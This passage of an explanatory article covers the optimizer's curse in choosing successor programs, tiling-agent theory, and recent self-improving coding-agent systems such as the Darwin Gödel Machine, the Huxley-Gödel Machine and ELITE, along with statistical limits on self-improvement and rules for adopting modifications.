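Suppose new lever programs are worth 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the present program is worth 0.656. One candidate scores 0.70 on a quick test with an error of 0.05. Its corrected estimate is halfway between 0.60 and 0.70, or 0.65, so the agent should keep its present program. Another candidate scores 0.69 on a longer test with an error of only 0.02. Its corrected estimate is about 0.678, so the agent should install this one, even though its raw estimate is lower. If all the tests were equally accurate, the correction would never change the order of the candidates, but it could still change whether the best one beat the present program.

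If the prior and the error distribution are right, choosing the candidate with the highest corrected figure does not reintroduce the optimizer's curse. Each corrected figure is the candidate's expected true value given the estimates, so it is what the agent should expect to get from whichever candidate it picks after seeing them. The original estimates lack this property because they are unbiased given the true values, which the agent doesn't know.

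Commenters on Muehlhauser's post asked where the prior should come from. One pointed out that the corrected figures still depend on earlier judgments, so the method may hide old mistakes. With many candidates of the same kind, the agent can learn the prior from the estimates themselves. If the scores of 100 lever programs have a variance of 0.005 and testing errors account for 0.0025 of it, the true values must have a variance of about 0.0025. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler also used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Learning the prior this way helps little with a radically new design, which may have nothing in common with the programs used to estimate it.

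### Maximizers that replace themselves at every stage

The curse also affects whether an expected-utility maximizer should choose another maximizer as its successor. Suppose a successor will have to choose between a safe option worth 0.5 and the three options from the first example, which are all truly worth 0. If it takes its estimates at face value, it gives up the safe option whenever its estimate for any of the three is above 0.5, which happens 67 per cent of the time. Its choice is worth 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.17, on average. A builder that knew this would rather install a program that doesn't maximize anything and always takes the safe option.

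Yudkowsky encountered this problem in *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, a 2014 report that grew out of a MIRI workshop that May. The agents in the report make a series of choices and replace themselves with a successor at each time step. Yudkowsky looked for conditions under which such an agent would choose another maximizer of the same kind. The optimizer's curse implied that, for the first condition he and the other participants analysed, maximizing at each stage was not the best policy.

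To avoid this, they constructed a function, η, that should allow maximizers to replace themselves with other maximizers. The report's abstract calls η "extremely artificial", so it is better evidence that stability is possible than that a realistic agent would be stable. They were still looking for the necessary and sufficient condition.

The example with the safe option fails the total-trust condition that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021, because the builder still expects 0 from an option that the successor rates above 0.5. A successor that corrected its estimates with the builder's own prior would satisfy the condition. In 2025, Demski and colleagues instead proved stability from assumptions about fairness and coordination.

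### Maximize, satisfice or meliorize

An agent can choose a successor without looking for the best one. A satisficer accepts any candidate above a fixed threshold. A meliorizer has a fallback option and switches to any candidate that looks better. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* compares these rules for agents that act on proofs.

A maximizer has to compare all its options, which is rarely practical. In the five-and-ten problem, a misleading proof can also make it take the $5 instead of the $10. Fallenstein shows that a meliorizer can make the same mistake. If its fallback is to take the $10, it may prove that doing so would yield only $1 and switch to the $5.

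A satisficer avoids this trap because it needs a proof about only the action it takes. But it has no reason to prefer a much better candidate to one that barely passes, which is also why it can accumulate barnacles.

Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier agents are meliorizers, and Soares later simplified the conditions under which one such agent can approve another. These agents avoid the five-and-ten problem by assuming a utility for every observation and action, including actions they don't take.

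Neither satisficing nor meliorizing removes the optimizer's curse. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 examines options that are all truly worth 0, with the same errors as before. The estimates it accepts average 1.14, a larger overestimate than the maximizer's 0.85. A meliorizer can get steadily worse. If every candidate is 0.02 worse than the program it would replace, and the comparison has an error of 0.05, the candidate will look better 34 per cent of the time, and the agent will switch to it. After examining ten such candidates, the agent will on average have switched three or four times and lost about 0.07.

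A meliorizer with perfect estimates can still get stuck. It rejects any change that makes the program worse at first, even if a second change would then make it much better.

### Testing instead of proving

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine switches to a new program only after proving that the switch is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. This first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite only the program around it.

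In each round, the system picks a parent agent from its archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has, but never reaches zero. An agent that scores poorly can therefore have better descendants many rounds later, so the system can get past the meliorizer's dead ends.

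Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds with models from 2024 and early 2025. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The system did better than both a system that always built on its latest version and one in which the original agent made all the modifications.

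Part of the best score in such a search can be luck. Suppose 80 agents can each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and each takes a test of 60 randomly chosen tasks. On average, the best score will be about 66 per cent. Luck matters less if all the agents face the same tasks, since an easy set then helps all of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the new features helped with other language models and other tasks, which luck on one test would not explain.

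The test is meant to measure both how well an agent solves tasks and how well it can improve its own code. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption and defend it by arguing that self-improvement is itself a coding task. (The agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.) But writing a good repair for someone else's program is a different task from choosing a modification that will lead to further improvements.

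### Scoring a program by its descendants

In the one-step equation, a successor's value includes everything that its own successors go on to do, which a test of the successor alone doesn't measure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) introduced later in 2025, tries to estimate this contribution. It scores an agent by the combined test results of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. This measure is called clade metaproductivity. The system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade.

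Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60. Agent B solves 9 of 20, and its descendants solve 36 of 60. A has the better individual score, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) has solved 40 per cent of its tasks, while B's has solved 56 per cent, so B is the more promising ancestor.

The system uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to modify next, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. It keeps a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, draws a random number from each, and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets tested further. The distributions also correct for small samples. If all success rates are equally likely at first, a clade that has solved three tasks out of three has an expected success rate of 80 per cent instead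 of 100.

The system's designers prove that, under assumptions that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* calls reasonable, an agent that knew the true clade metaproductivity of every program could simulate a Gödel machine. This is plausible because a Gödel machine also has to judge a rewrite by all the later rewrites it leads to. But true clade metaproductivity depends on descendants that don't exist yet, and the running system can only estimate it from those it has made and tested. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, accordingly describes the measure as a way to approximate the Gödel machine. The theorem doesn't establish how good the approximation is after a given number of tests.

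By late 2026, both systems had become standard points of comparison. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) added comparisons between lineages. In November, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removed the task tests from the search altogether. Its system, ELITE, proposes several improvements to the current agent and applies each one to a separate copy. A language model then reads the modified programs, identifies which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current one if it passes fixed checks that it runs properly.

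| System | Score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% |

ELITE took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their final scores differ by fewer than two tasks, so the experiment can't reliably rank the three methods. It shows that reading a successor's code can sometimes replace testing it on tasks. A lucky test score can't make ELITE overrate a candidate, but the model that reads the code may favour changes that only look useful. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks for working code, performance collapsed.

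### How large the search can be

A good score is weaker evidence of a candidate's quality when the agent has more candidates to choose from. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a version of this for agents that learn to predict labels from examples. A set of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if, with enough examples, the agent will very probably choose a model almost as accurate as the best in the set, whatever the distribution of the examples. They show that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all models it could reach through its modifications has bounded capacity.

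One measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials up to degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. An agent that can use degree 9 can therefore match any labels on ten points. If those labels come from coin tosses, its model can still match them but will predict new labels no better than chance.

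If the agent's utility rewards it for fitting the data it has, it may have a reason to keep raising the polynomial's degree. Each change increases its utility, but without a limit on the degree, the guarantee no longer holds. Changing how the agent searches for a polynomial doesn't affect the guarantee, because the set of possible models stays the same.

The limit on capacity has to cover the whole set of successors the agent can reach, not just each successor separately. A successor that contains one fixed labelling rule has no capacity to fit data, but if the agent can replace it with a successor containing any other rule, the agent can fit any data by choosing the right successor.

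Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if it improves accuracy on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap. The cap rises with the number of training examples, so an agent with more data can use more flexible models.

The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A successor that changed its environment, or moved to a new one, would violate this assumption. Without the guarantee, the agent would fail on some distributions, but not necessarily on the one it faces.

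### When to adopt a tested successor

A modification that fixes an agent's failures may break something that used to work. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how much such breakage an agent can tolerate. They assume that only the harness changes, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a language model.

Let *J* be the agent's average reward over its users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Z* the share of attempts that fail. Let *L* be the part of a modification's gain that comes from tasks the agent now fails, and *D* the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where it now succeeds. In the worst case, all the changes on successful tasks are losses, so

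$$J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{old}}\;\ge\;L-(1-Z)\,D.$$

If the agent fails 30 per cent of the time, and *L* = 0.05 and *D* = 0.04, then the modification gains at least 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.022.

The agent has only estimates of these quantities, so under Cai and colleagues' rule it deducts the possible errors before approving a modification. Suppose the estimates of *L* and *D* could each be wrong by 0.01 and the estimate of *Z* by 0.02. The guaranteed gain is then 0.04 − 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.004, so the agent still approves the modification. If the estimate of *L* could be wrong by 0.02, the guaranteed gain would be −0.006 and the agent would reject the modification.

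This prevents the steady decline of the meliorizer that switches whenever a candidate looks better. Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of modifications, even if later candidates depend on earlier results. If the error limits have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each of 50 steps, the total gain has at least a 95 per cent chance of matching or exceeding the sum of the guarantees. The agent has to collect fresh comparison data after each change. The users' tasks must also stay the same, or the agent has to subtract an allowance for the shift.

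This caution puts a ceiling on performance. If each task counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule allows a *D* of up to 0.04, and estimation errors subtract another 0.03, then the rule can't approve any further improvement to an agent that already succeeds about 93.3 per cent of the time. Even fixing every remaining failure would gain too little to outweigh the losses the rule assumes. Cai and colleagues show that an agent can exceed this ceiling by measuring each candidate's actual losses on tasks that used to succeed, although smaller gains can require more testing to confirm.

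An agent also needs candidates that are good enough to approve. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, 20 independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. A successful modification can lower these odds. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first modification improves performance, but the improved agent has no chance of producing another acceptable modification. The agent can't predict this from a task score, and can detect it from the clade measure only after the new agent has had some descendants.
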